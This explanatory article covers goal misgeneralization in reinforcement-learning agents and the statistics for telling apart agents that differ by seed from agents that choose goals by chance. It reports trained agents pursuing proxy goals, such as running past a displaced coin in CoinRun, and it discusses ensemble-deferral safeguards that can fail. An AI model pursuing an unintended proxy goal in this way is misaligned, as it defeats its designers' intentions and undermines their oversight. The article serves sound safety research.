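# Do Retrained AI Agents Differ in Their Goals, or Does Each Agent Choose by Chance?

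## Fixed differences between agents or chance within each agent

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers study it mostly in reinforcement learning, where a neural network acts in an environment such as a video game and an algorithm adjusts the network to make rewarded behavior more likely. Even when the reward contains no mistake, the failure can arise whenever two goals earn the same reward throughout training, because the reward then cannot favor one over the other.

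Suppose that designers train many networks in the same way, test them where the two goals are separated, and find that about half of the test episodes end at each goal. This could happen because half of the networks always seek one goal and half always seek the other, or because each network seeks one goal in some episodes and the other goal in the rest. A designer deciding whether to use one of these networks needs to know which explanation is right.

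Here, an *agent* is one network produced by one training run. A *seed* is the number that fixes the random parts of that run. These include the network's starting weights, the randomness in its decisions, and the noise and starting positions in the environment, according to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Two agents that differ only in seed were trained with the same design choices, so any differences between them are due to chance. The *intended goal* is what the designers wanted the agent to pursue, and a *proxy goal* is another goal that earned the same reward in training because it coincided with the intended one. A *distinguishing level* is a test situation in which the two goals call for different behavior.

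Chance could plausibly determine which goal an agent learns. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that two settings of a network's weights can do equally well in training but behave differently afterwards. Which one training produces depends partly on the network's inductive biases (its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others) and partly on random effects such as the starting weights. Strong biases would make all agents alike, so the random seed matters more when the biases are weak.

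### The CoinRun experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of the problem, which had been discussed informally since at least 2016. Its main example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated 100,000 levels so that memorizing a route would not help. In training, the coin always stood at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so the agent earned exactly the same reward whether its goal was to get the coin or to go right.

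For the test, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place within the agent's reach. The agent still crossed the level competently but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end. To find out whether it was heading right or heading for the end wall, they made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, which favors the explanation that it was heading right.

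Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents on levels where the coin was sometimes at the end and sometimes in a random place. When only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents pursued the coin far more reliably at test, and larger shares helped further. Since an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, they also calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even agents that had never met a displaced coin in training missed it less often than this baseline predicts. Shah and colleagues, who repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and averaged over ten seeds, found almost no difference from the baseline. In their version, agents collected coins anywhere in the level if the training coins were scattered over just its rightmost fifth.

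A small share of distinguishing levels is not always enough to prevent training from producing an agent that pursues the proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a short argument why. Suppose the total reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. In practice, training stops within some distance ε of the optimum. If α is no larger than ε, training may produce this agent.

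The experiments varied the share of levels in which the cheese was away from its usual place, from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0 and 100% as baselines. In a maze where a mouse looks for cheese that nearly always lies in the top-left corner, standard training kept producing agents that misgeneralized until the cheese lay elsewhere in about 10% of levels. In a maze where the cheese usually sits on a dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Results may be mixed at shares between those that produce agents seeking the corner or dish and those that produce agents seeking the cheese, and a split of about half and half is most likely in that range.

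### Incompetent agents also look random

An agent can also produce mixed results because it can no longer play the game reliably. An agent that reaches the displaced coin in half of its episodes and dies at an obstacle in the rest has only one goal, but it scores the same as an agent that takes the coin half the time and runs to the end the other half. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted deaths and stuck agents separately, on levels like those in training, and used the term "goal misgeneralization" only for episodes in which the agent missed the coin and reached the end.

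Their formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is steering toward some goal, or it is following a rule that turns what it sees into moves, with no goal involved. In a small grid world, where the calculation is feasible, the goal-directed explanation had probability 0.9999 for an agent that walked efficiently to the wrong place, and 0.07 for one that moved at random until it reached a memorized route. An agent that picked one of two goals by chance at the start of each episode would pass this test easily, because every path would lead to a goal and the randomness would show only across episodes.

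Shah and colleagues add a condition: the agent must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, in the sense that a little extra tuning would get it to do so. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made a practical check of a similar kind. They measured how well their agents did on levels where the goals agree, and how much reward the agents would have collected on distinguishing levels if the proxy goal had carried the reward. Low scores on the true goal went with high scores on the proxy, which points to a wrong goal and away from plain failure. (Some failure is unavoidable in their mazes, because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in around 7% of the randomly generated distinguishing levels.)

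*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) has the clearest records of agents' choices. Brown and Young put agents in mazes with two objects and recorded how often each agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. They treated the last figure as a measure of incapacity and left it out when comparing the other two. That figure would still miss an agent that wanders until it bumps into an object, and so reaches each about equally often. But such an agent would have no stable ranking of objects, and these agents did have one. After giving each object a single score per agent, Brown and Young could predict the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs they had held back.

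### Three populations with the same average

If 100 competent agents trained from 100 seeds each play the same number of distinguishing levels, and half of all the episodes end at the intended goal, then the *pooled rate*, the share across all agents, is one half. Each agent's *choice probability* is the long-run share of distinguishing levels in which it pursues the intended goal. The pooled rate estimates the average of the 100 choice probabilities but does not show how they are spread.

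The agents' choice probabilities may be spread as widely as possible, with 50 agents that always seek the coin and 50 that always run to the end. Chance then affects training but not the choices the trained agents make. The variance of the true choice probabilities across seeds, or *between-seed variance*, is 0.25, its maximum.

Alternatively, all 100 agents may be the same, each going for the coin with probability one half on every distinguishing level. The between-seed variance would then be zero. Such an agent may end up in different places when run twice on an identical level. This *within-agent chance* is possible because this kind of network outputs a probability for each possible move, and the program draws a move from those probabilities.

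The agents in the remaining population show *context dependence*. Every agent seeks the coin in some situations, such as when it lies close to the direct route, and runs to the end in all others, so the outcome within any one level is certain. The test levels happen to contain equal numbers of each situation. Every agent's choice probability across the test levels is therefore again one half, and the between-seed variance is again zero, so a table of success rates by agent would look much as it does for agents that choose by chance. The 50% depends on the test set as well as the agents, and a different mixture of levels would change it.

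Real populations can combine all of these, but the pure cases show why the difference matters. Say a developer trains one agent, tests it on one distinguishing level and sees it take the coin. If preferences are fixed, that episode shows what this agent prefers, though the odds for the next agent trained are still even. If agents choose by chance, the episode doesn't make this agent any more likely to take the coin next time. About three of the 100 agents would pass five tests in a row, and those three would then fail as often as the others. However, a long series of tests on one agent would give the failure rate for every agent the recipe produces. If the choice depends on context, a passed test shows that the agent will take the coin on that level and others like it. Repeating the same level would add nothing, because any failures would come on levels the developer has not tried.

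Choosing among trained agents works well when each agent's preference is fixed. If a developer trains five agents and tests each once, the probability of finding at least one that always seeks the coin is 97%. If agents choose by chance, the same procedure only selects those that happened to seek the coin in the test. Selection does no better if the same situations trigger the proxy goal in all agents. The developer then has to find those situations and either add them to training or keep the agent away from them. If the situations differ from seed to seed, selection helps somewhat.

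Shah and colleagues discuss another safeguard, which is to run several trained networks side by side and defer to a human when they disagree. Five agents drawn from the population with fixed preferences would disagree on 15 out of 16 occasions, so the system would nearly always defer. Five agents with the same context dependence would never disagree, so the system would never defer, even in the half of test levels where all five would head for the wrong goal.

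### What an average over seeds conceals

The careful minimax-regret study by Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows how the usual way of reporting results leaves open whether retrained agents differ in their goals or each agent chooses by chance. It compares standard training with methods that seek out the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. Each point in the main plots is an average return on 256 distinguishing levels, averaged again over seeds, with a shaded band of one standard error. The appendices on proxy reward, longer training and different ways of showing the maze to the agent report results the same way. The paper gives no results for individual seeds, but its purpose hardly required them, since it was testing whether certain training methods reduce misgeneralization on average.

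The width of the shaded band gives some evidence about whether seeds differ. Suppose there are eight seeds, and an agent scores 1 for choosing the intended goal and 0 for the proxy. If four agents always choose one goal and four always choose the other, the standard error is about 0.19. If all eight choose by chance and each is tested on 256 levels, it is about 0.01. A wide band around a middling average therefore suggests that seeds differ, but it doesn't show how. A band of 0.12 around one half could come from eight agents spaced evenly between never and always choosing the intended goal, or from two groups of four that choose it 17% and 83% of the time. A narrow band is equally consistent with chance and with choices that depend on context.

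Abdel Sadek and colleagues show results for single agents only in a set of heat maps for the cheese-in-the-corner maze. They kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed, moved the cheese through 122 positions, and colored each position by the agent's average return. Some maps have blind spots, cheese positions at which the agent does badly, which looks like context dependence. But each map covers only the agent from the first of eight seeds, so we can't tell whether the other seven had the same blind spots. Each color also represents an average over at least four episodes, so a middling color could come from an agent that succeeds on some attempts and fails on others.

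The earlier papers don't help here either. Langosco and colleagues write that the behavior was consistent across several seeds, but they don't give figures for each. Even if so, this is little evidence about split results, because agents can hardly differ when nearly every episode ends at the proxy goal. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a grid world with apples to collect, monsters to avoid and shields for protection. Agents trained on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. On average, their behavior lay between the intended goal and the full proxy. Interpreting such an average requires looking at individual agents, but Shah and colleagues discarded the best and worst of the ten seeds in each condition and averaged the other eight.

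Reinforcement learning researchers have known for years that seeds affect scores, if not goals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs on a simulated running task that differed only in seed. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly on a standard test (p = 0.0016). *Let's Play Again*, a 2019 paper on Atari games, separates the variability of one trained agent from the variability between seeds and warns that an average is misleading when the distribution of scores has several peaks. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the average return is about −425, but the typical agent gets −450 and a minority get −250. If every agent got one of those two returns, one in eight would be in the minority, and none would perform like the average.

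Brown and Young's data have the opposite gap, because they used only one seed for each training recipe. They ran 298 agents through 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, or 27,600 episodes per agent. The resulting choice frequencies can show a graded choice within one agent, such as 60 to 40, although the layout of the maze may account for part of it. Brown and Young argue that the many symmetrical variations among their recipes serve a similar purpose to extra seeds. That is reasonable for general trends, but it does not show how far two agents from the same recipe would differ.

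## What repeated tests of each agent can reveal

Retrained agents differ in their goals if their choice probabilities vary, and a simple model shows how much testing it takes to measure that variation. Suppose that training gives agent i a choice probability p_i, drawn at random from an unknown distribution with mean μ and variance σ², where σ² is the between-seed variance. A researcher trains n agents and tests each of them t times. In each test, agent i pursues the intended goal with probability p_i, independently of its other results. The model fits well if each test uses a fresh level from one large pool, although any effect of the situation then counts as chance.

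Statisticians have long used the same model for students answering exam questions, litters of puppies and counties voting in elections. Their results about this model apply directly to agents.

### One test per agent

A newly trained agent pursues the intended goal in its first test with probability μ, the average of all the choice probabilities it might have had. If each of n agents takes just one test, the results are therefore like n independent coin flips, each with probability μ of giving the intended goal, and no other feature of the distribution of choice probabilities affects them.

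Testing each agent once therefore cannot show whether half the agents always take the coin and half never do, or whether every agent chooses by chance. In either case, about 50 of 100 agents will take the coin, give or take 5. Training a million agents would only make the estimate of μ more precise.

### What a second test adds

A second test shows how often agents repeat themselves. An agent with choice probability p gives the same result twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Writing p as 0.5 + d, where d is the agent's distance from even odds, turns this into 0.5 + 2d². If μ is 0.5, the average of d² over all agents is σ², so the chance that an agent's two results agree is

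0.5 + 2σ².

If every agent has a choice probability of 0.5, agreement is 50%. If choice probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their variance σ² is 1/12 and agreement rises to 67%. If half the agents have a choice probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, σ² is 0.16 and agreement is 82%. With 100 agents, the observed agreement has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so 67% would be clearly distinguishable from 50%. With 20 agents, the standard error is about 11 points, so agreement would need to be closer to 82% to be clearly distinguishable from 50%.

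For other values of μ the formula is 1 − 2μ(1−μ) + 2σ², so 50% is the right baseline only when the pooled rate is close to one half. Identical agents that each pursue the intended goal 80% of the time will choose the same goal in two tests 68% of the time, about as often as agents whose individual rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

The other agents' results also affect what a researcher should believe about any one agent. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives the example of someone who flips many coins twice each and gets all four sequences of heads and tails equally often. Almost all the coins must then be close to fair, including most of those that landed heads twice. Similarly, if an agent has pursued the intended goal in both of its tests, the chance that it will do so a third time depends on how the probability of choosing that goal varies across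 agents. The chance is 50% if every agent's probability is 0.5, 75% if the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 89% if half the agents have a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1.

Tian and colleagues used this reasoning to study whether the chance that a puppy is male differs between litters. Each litter corresponds to an agent, and each puppy to a test. They used the litters with at least ten puppies from about 8,000 recorded by the Norwegian Kennel Club. They estimated the average chance of a male at 0.497 and the average of its square at 0.249. Subtracting the square of the first figure from the second gives a variance of about 0.002, and they could not distinguish the distribution from one in which every litter has even odds.

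### Measuring the spread

With more tests, a researcher can compare the agents' observed rates, meaning the share of its t tests in which each agent pursued the intended goal. Their variance has two parts. The choice probabilities themselves have variance σ², and the observed rate of an agent with choice probability p varies around p with variance p(1−p)/t. The average of p(1−p) over agents is μ(1−μ) − σ², so the total variance is

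μ(1−μ)/t + (1 − 1/t)σ².

With only one test per agent, the σ² term vanishes, so σ² cannot be measured. The first term is the spread that identical agents would show, and it shrinks as the number of tests per agent, t, grows. Any spread beyond the first term is overdispersion.

Dividing σ² by μ(1−μ) gives the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 for identical agents to 1 for agents that each give the same result in every test. It is also the ordinary correlation between an agent's results in any two tests. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses the same ratio for AI systems that attempt many problems repeatedly, with each problem taking the place of an agent.

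| Choice probabilities | σ² | Agreement between two tests | Intraclass correlation | Standard deviation of observed rates over ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.083 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Half at 0.9, half at 0.1 | 0.16 | 82% | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The raw variance of the observed rates overstates σ² because it includes chance variation in each agent's results. Kania, Wasserman and Balakrishnan (2025), in *Testing Random Effects for Binomial Data*, correct for this by subtracting the average of r(1−r)/(t−1), where r is an agent's observed rate and t is its number of tests. Suppose that ten tests per agent give observed rates with a variance of 0.100, and that r(1−r) averages 0.150. The estimate of σ² is then 0.100 − 0.150/9, or 0.083. This estimate is correct on average for any distribution of choice probabilities, as long as each agent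 takes at least two tests. Kania and colleagues also prove that two tests per agent are enough to detect any spread in choice probabilities, given enough agents.

The usual test for overdispersion, Cochran's chi-squared test, can mislead when the pooled rate is close to 0 or 1. It compares the variance of the observed rates with the variance expected from identical agents, and its standard cutoff assumes that neither outcome is rare. Kania and colleagues reanalyzed 42 trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, in which few patients had heart attacks. For the control groups, Cochran's test gave a p-value of almost zero, strong evidence that the trials differed, but versions corrected for bias gave 0.285. Agents that nearly always run to the end of the level would produce similarly sparse data.

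### How many tests the shape needs

A between-seed variance of 0.16 could come from two separate groups of agents or from a graded preference. Telling these apart requires knowing more about the distribution than its mean and variance, and the number of tests per agent limits how much more a researcher can learn.

An agent that pursues the intended goal with probability p does so in exactly x of t tests with probability C·p^x·(1−p)^(t−x), where C is the number of orders in which the x successes can fall. Multiplied out, this contains no power of p higher than p^t. Averaging it over agents therefore involves only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^t, which are the first t moments of the distribution. If two populations share these moments, each possible result of t tests is equally likely in both, so t tests per agent cannot distinguish them. Ye and Bickel (2021), in *Binomial Mixture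 Model With U-shape Constraint*, trace this limit to work from 1963 and note that it holds however many agents there are. The probabilities of the possible results do determine all t moments. For instance, the average of p³ is the chance that a randomly chosen agent pursues the intended goal in three tests out of three.

A population of two groups has three unknowns (the two choice probabilities and the share of agents in one group), but two tests per agent supply only two equations (*Mixtures of Experts Models*, 2018). Suppose the probability of pursuing the intended goal has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16 across agents. Half the agents could have a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, or 39% could always pursue the intended goal while the other 61% do so 18% of the time. A third test distinguishes these populations, because 36.5% of agents would pursue the intended goal in all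 three tests in the first population and 39.4% in the second.

In general, K groups have 2K − 1 unknowns, and estimating them takes 2K − 1 tests of each agent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies this rule to a language model that rates the same items repeatedly, and concludes that sorting the items into two hidden classes takes at least three ratings of each item. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) proves that 2K − 1 tests are enough for any kind of observation and that 2K − 2 are sometimes too few.

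That rule assumes that the researcher already knows the number of groups. If the aim is to find out whether there are groups at all, three tests are not enough for two groups, but four are. Suppose that the true groups are at a and b, and consider the polynomial

q(p) = (p − a)²(p − b)².

The polynomial q(p) = (p − a)²(p − b)² is zero at a and b and positive everywhere else. Since every agent is at a or b, the average of q over the population is zero. The highest power in q is p⁴, so the results of four tests per agent determine this average. Any other population that gives the same results must therefore also have an average of zero. Because q is never negative, all of that population's agents must also be at a or b, and the mean of p then determines the share in each group. Four tests therefore rule out every alternative, graded or not. The same argument with K squared factors shows that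 2K tests are enough for K groups. *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2016) proves the corresponding result for observations of any kind, with other finite sets of groups as the alternatives.

The argument fails with three tests because no cubic polynomial can touch zero at two points inside the range and stay positive everywhere else. A graded population can therefore produce the same three-test results as the 0.9 and 0.1 groups. One example uses the beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters. When both parameters equal α, the curve is symmetric around 0.5 and has variance 1/(4(2α + 1)). Setting α to 0.28125 gives a variance of 0.16, the same as in the two-group population, and symmetry makes the third moment match too. This curve is U-shaped, with 58% of agents within 0.1 of either end. But 17% of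 its agents have choice probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, while the two-group population has none in that range.

| Tests in which the agent pursues the intended goal | Half at 0.9, half at 0.1 | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 3 out of 3 | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| 1 or 2 out of 3 | 27.0% | 27.0% |
| 0 or 4 out of 4 | 65.6% | 67.2% |
| 1 or 3 out of 4 | 29.5% | 23.1% |
| 2 out of 4 | 4.9% | 9.7% |

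Four tests per agent are enough only in principle. Among 100 agents, about 5 would split their four tests evenly if there are two groups, and about 10 would if the beta distribution is right. A count of 7 is about equally likely under both. Methods for finding groups, such as the dip test and fitted mixtures, therefore work better with many more tests per agent.

Perfectly consistent agents are easier to recognize. If the groups are at exactly 0 and 1, the polynomial p(1−p) can replace q, because it is zero at both ends and positive in between, and no choice probability lies outside that range. Its highest power is p², so two tests of each agent are enough. Its average is half the share of agents whose two results differ, so if no agent ever switches, all of them must be perfectly consistent. Two tests are also enough to recognize identical agents, since the average of (p − a)² is zero only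 if every agent has choice probability a. A finite sample leaves some doubt. If each of 100 agents departed from its preferred goal 1.5% of the time, there would still be a 5% chance that all of them repeated themselves in two tests.

Recording more than two outcomes can also reduce the number of tests each agent needs. Suppose a maze contains three objects and the researcher notes which one the agent reaches first. Vandermeulen and Scott show that three tests per agent are enough to fit three groups, provided that no group's odds are a weighted combination of the other groups' odds. With only two outcomes, three groups would require five tests per agent.

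### Lord's problem

The same limit applies to exam scores. In his 1967 paper *Estimating True-Score Distributions in Psychological Testing (an Empirical Bayes Estimation Problem)*, the psychometrician Frederic Lord tried to infer the distribution of examinees' true scores from the number of questions each answered correctly, partly to learn whether that distribution is bimodal. He showed that even an infinite number of examinees would not reveal its exact form, because a test with n questions determines only the distribution's first n moments. A very irregular distribution of true scores can produce the same smooth distribution of observed scores as a smooth one.

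Lord dealt with this by assuming that the true distribution is smooth. His tests typically had more than 15 questions, and two smooth distributions that share that many moments lie close to the same polynomial, so they cannot differ much. Without this assumption, his estimates were unusable. When he fitted the scores of 3,135 people on a 15-question test exactly, the curve swung wildly and fell below zero in places.

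Tian and colleagues studied how accurately the distribution can be estimated without assuming anything about it. They measured error by the earth mover's distance, the average amount by which the choice probabilities would have to shift to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. A plain histogram of observed rates can have an error of order 1/√t even with unlimited agents, because each observed rate is off by about that much. Their method estimates the first t moments and finds a distribution that matches them. With enough agents, its error is at most about π/t, so doubling the number of tests halves the bound. But the number of agents that guarantees this bound grows exponentially with t.

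No method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than 1/t. Tian and colleagues prove that for any method and any number of agents, the expected error exceeds 1/(4t) for some population. The beta example shows why. The beta population lies about 0.12 from the 0.9 and 0.1 groups in earth mover's distance, but three tests per agent produce the same distribution of results for both. Any estimate based on those tests must therefore be off by at least 0.06 for at least one of them.

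These bounds are loose when t is small. With ten tests per agent, π/t is 0.31, which is more than the distance of 0.25 between a population whose chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and one where every agent's chance is 0.5. The method was much more accurate on real data than these bounds guarantee. Tian and colleagues used records of 25,156 flights, with at least 50 departures each, to estimate how the chance of a delay varies from flight to flight. Using only 6 or 10 departures per flight, they closely recovered the distribution in the full records.

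Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, studied a method that picks the distribution under which the observed results are most probable. Its error is also of order 1/t as long as t, the number of tests per agent, is at most about the logarithm of n, the number of agents. Beyond that point the error falls only as 1/√(t log n), so halving it takes four times as many tests. They prove that no other method's error falls faster in this range. The logarithm of 100 is 4.6, which suggests that with 100 agents the error stops falling as 1/t after a handful of tests, although the theory leaves out constant factors. Once the number of tests per agent exceeds the number of agents, the error is of order 1/√n, and only more agents can reduce it substantially.

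Election results from 3,109 US counties show how much the choice of method can matter. Kania and colleagues took the winning party in each county in the eight presidential elections from 1976 to 2004 and applied both methods to half of the counties. Maximum likelihood put the counties in three clusters (consistently Democratic, consistently Republican and swing), whereas matching moments gave a more graded distribution. The first eight moments of the two fits were nearly the same. If they had been identical, eight elections could not have distinguished the fits. But most of the tests that Kania and colleagues ran on the other half of the counties rejected the graded fit, and none rejected the clustered one. A somewhat blurred version of the three clusters might also have passed.

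*Minimax Rates for Learning Smooth Populations of Parameters* (Lee and Kennedy, 2026) shows how much Lord's assumption of smoothness helps. The number of tests per agent, t, determines which features of the distribution a researcher can recover, and the number of agents, n, determines how accurately. When t is below about the logarithm of n, different smooth distributions can produce identical results, and training more agents does not remove the error. When t reaches about n^(2/(2s+1)), where s measures the smoothness of the curve, the error falls as fast with n as it would if the researcher could see every choice probability directly. For a moderately smooth curve (s = 2), this takes about 6 tests per agent with 100 agents and 16 with 1,000, again ignoring constant factors. But sharply separate groups do not form a smooth curve, so the assumption rules them out in advance. It suits a researcher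 who already has reason to believe that preferences are graded and wants to know the shape of their distribution.

### More agents or more tests

Studies of trained agents usually have few agents and many tests of each, because each new agent requires a whole training run while another test episode takes very little computation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for example, tested only eight agents, but ran each on 256 levels. Exams and elections have the opposite pattern, with many subjects and few tests of each.

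Even if training were free, running more tests per agent would often be a good use of episodes. According to Kania and colleagues, with n agents and t tests per agent, the smallest standard deviation of choice probabilities that one can reliably detect is of order 1/(√t·n^¼) until t reaches about √n. In that range, halving this standard deviation takes four times as many tests per agent or sixteen times as many agents. Beyond that range, the limit is of order 1/√n, however many tests each agent gets.

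With 800 test episodes, researchers could test 400 agents twice each or 8 agents a hundred times each. If every agent's choice probability is 0.5, the standard error of the σ² estimate is 0.013 with 400 agents and 0.0013 with 8, and the smaller sample needs only one-fiftieth of the training runs. If half of all agents have a choice probability of 0.9 and half 0.1, the larger sample gives a better estimate, with a standard error of about 0.01 against 0.03, because a sample of eight often doesn't split four and four. Even so, an estimate of 0.16 with a standard error of 0.03 leaves little doubt that the agents differ. A hundred tests per agent also measure each agent's choice probability to within about 0.03, while two tests give little information about any single agent.

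The right balance depends on the price of training. Let one training run cost as much as c test episodes. For a fixed budget, a researcher measures the average μ most precisely by choosing

t = √(c·(μ(1−μ) − σ²)/σ²).

If c is 10,000, this comes to about 140 tests per agent when choice probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, and 75 when half the agents have a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. When agents differ more, it is better to train another one after fewer tests.

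Testing each agent more times cannot make up for too few agents when a researcher wants to predict what the recipe will produce next. If two groups are equally common, a sample of eight agents estimates each group's share with a standard error of 0.18, even if the researcher classifies every agent correctly. A small sample can also miss a rare group entirely. If one agent in 20 has an unusual preference, a sample of eight will contain no such agent 66% of the time, and it takes 59 agents to bring that risk below 5%.

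## Telling two groups of agents from a graded preference

Someone with a table of test results can first check whether the agents differ at all, and then whether they fall into separate groups or lie along a continuum. The second step takes far more data. Suppose ten agents, each trained from a different seed, take ten tests each and pursue the intended goal 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 6, 8, 8, 9 and 10 times. The pooled rate is one half.

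### Testing for any difference

The null hypothesis of an overdispersion test is that all agents have the same choice probability. Let x_i be the number of its t tests in which agent i pursued the intended goal, and p̂ the pooled rate. The usual statistic, Cochran's, is

X² = Σ (x_i − t·p̂)² / (t·p̂·(1 − p̂)).

To calculate X², take the squared distance between each agent's count and the expected count, add these up, and divide by the variance that chance alone would give. If the null hypothesis is true, X² roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, whose average is n − 1. In the example, the squared distances add up to 120 and the variance is 2.5, so X² is 48. With ten identical agents, X² would average 9, exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time, and reach 48 less than once in a million tables.

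The sum was already familiar when Hoel (1947), in *Discriminating Between Binomial Distributions*, proved that it gives nearly the best possible test against one kind of extra spread. The proof, like the usual cutoff, requires that neither outcome is rare. Tarone (1979), in *Testing the Goodness of Fit of the Binomial Distribution*, derived a closely related test that is the most powerful one in large samples if the choice probabilities follow a beta distribution. It also allows a different number of tests, t_i, for each agent:

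Z = [Σ (x_i − t_i·p̂)² / (p̂(1 − p̂)) − Σ t_i] / √(2 Σ t_i(t_i − 1)).

Under the null hypothesis, Z roughly follows a standard normal distribution, and large positive values, such as the 9.0 in the example, indicate overdispersion. When all agents take the same number of tests, Z is X² shifted and rescaled, so Tarone's test adds little. With very few agents or tests, it is safer to shuffle the individual results among the agents many times and count how often the shuffled tables give an X² at least as large as the real one.

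A significant result shows that agents differ, but not that they form groups. The average of X² is about

(n − 1)(1 + (t − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the intraclass correlation, so it depends on how much the choice probabilities vary and not on the shape of their distribution. With ten agents and ten tests each, X² averages about 61 both for the population with half its agents at 0.9 and half at 0.1 and for the U-shaped beta distribution with the same variance.

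A significant result also doesn't show that the differences are large. With eight agents and 256 levels each, as in the minimax-regret study, the test would give a significant result about half the time even if the agents' choice probabilities had a standard deviation of only 0.03.

The choice of levels can distort X² in either direction. If each agent gets its own set of levels and some sets favor the coin, identical agents will look different. If all agents play the same levels and the level alone decides the outcome, every agent gets the same count and X² is zero. An X² far below n − 1 is therefore a sign of context dependence. Lindsey and Altham fitted five models of extra spread to a single data set and gave three reasons why some of them fitted badly: unusually small variation like this, an excess of extreme results, and subjects who reacted differently to a treatment.

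### A model of graded preference

The beta-binomial model describes agents that differ by degrees. Each agent's choice probability comes from a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and the agent chooses with that probability in each of its t tests. The average choice probability is α/(α + β), and the intraclass correlation is 1/(α + β + 1). The beta density has a single interior peak if both parameters are above 1, is flat if both equal 1, and is U-shaped if both are below 1. If only one is below 1, the density rises toward one end.

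With a mean of one half, the curve is therefore U-shaped whenever the intraclass correlation is above one third. A beta distribution can represent widely spread agents only by putting many of them near 0 and 1. It cannot have peaks at 0.2 and 0.8, for instance.

The best fit to the ten agents is a shallow U (α = β = 0.79), but a flat distribution fits almost as well. The log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the observed table) is −23.86 for the best fit and −23.98 for the flat one. It is −25.48 for a curve with a single hump in the middle (α = β = 2), which is still within the usual 95% confidence range. Ten agents are plenty to show overdispersion, but too few to show whether even this simple curve has a peak or a valley in the middle.

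### Fitting two groups

In the two-group mixture model, a share s of the agents have a high choice probability, h, and the rest have a low one, l. If the analyst knew which agents belonged to which group, they could estimate h and l from the groups' pooled rates. Expectation-maximization handles the unknown group membership by alternating between two steps.

The first step uses the current guesses for s, h and l to calculate the probability that each agent is in the high group. For an agent with x successes this is

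w = s·h^x·(1 − h)^(t−x) / [s·h^x·(1 − h)^(t−x) + (1 − s)·l^x·(1 − l)^(t−x)].

The second step updates the guesses, counting each agent as partly in both groups. The new s is the average of w, and the new h is Σwx/(tΣw). The new l uses the same formula as h, with 1 − w in place of w.

Suppose the analyst starts with s = 0.5, h = 0.7 and l = 0.3. An agent with four successes then has a probability of 0.155 of being in the high group. Because the ten counts are symmetrical around five, s stays at 0.5 and l stays equal to 1 − h.

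| Round | h at the start | w for 2 successes | w for 4 | w for 6 | w for 8 | New h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.006 | 0.155 | 0.845 | 0.994 | 0.812 |
| 2 | 0.812 | 0.0002 | 0.051 | 0.949 | 0.9998 | 0.818 |
| 3 | 0.818 | 0.0001 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.9999 | 0.818 |

Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged. The procedure can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so analysts usually run it from several starting points.

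The calculation assumes that there are two groups, so the high probabilities in the table are not evidence that two exist. The same procedure would also divide agents from a flat distribution into a high and a low group, and would assign most of them to one or the other with high probability.

### Comparing the two models

The two-group model fits the ten agents slightly better than the beta-binomial does, with a log-likelihood of −23.45 compared with −23.86. But it has three adjustable parameters instead of two, so it can match data more easily. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this by adding twice the number of parameters to minus twice the log-likelihood, and lower values are better.

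| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common choice probability | 1 | −38.79 | 79.6 |
| Beta-binomial | 2 | −23.86 | 51.7 |
| Two groups | 3 | −23.45 | 52.9 |

The common probability is out of the question, but a difference of 1.2 between the other two models is too small to decide anything.

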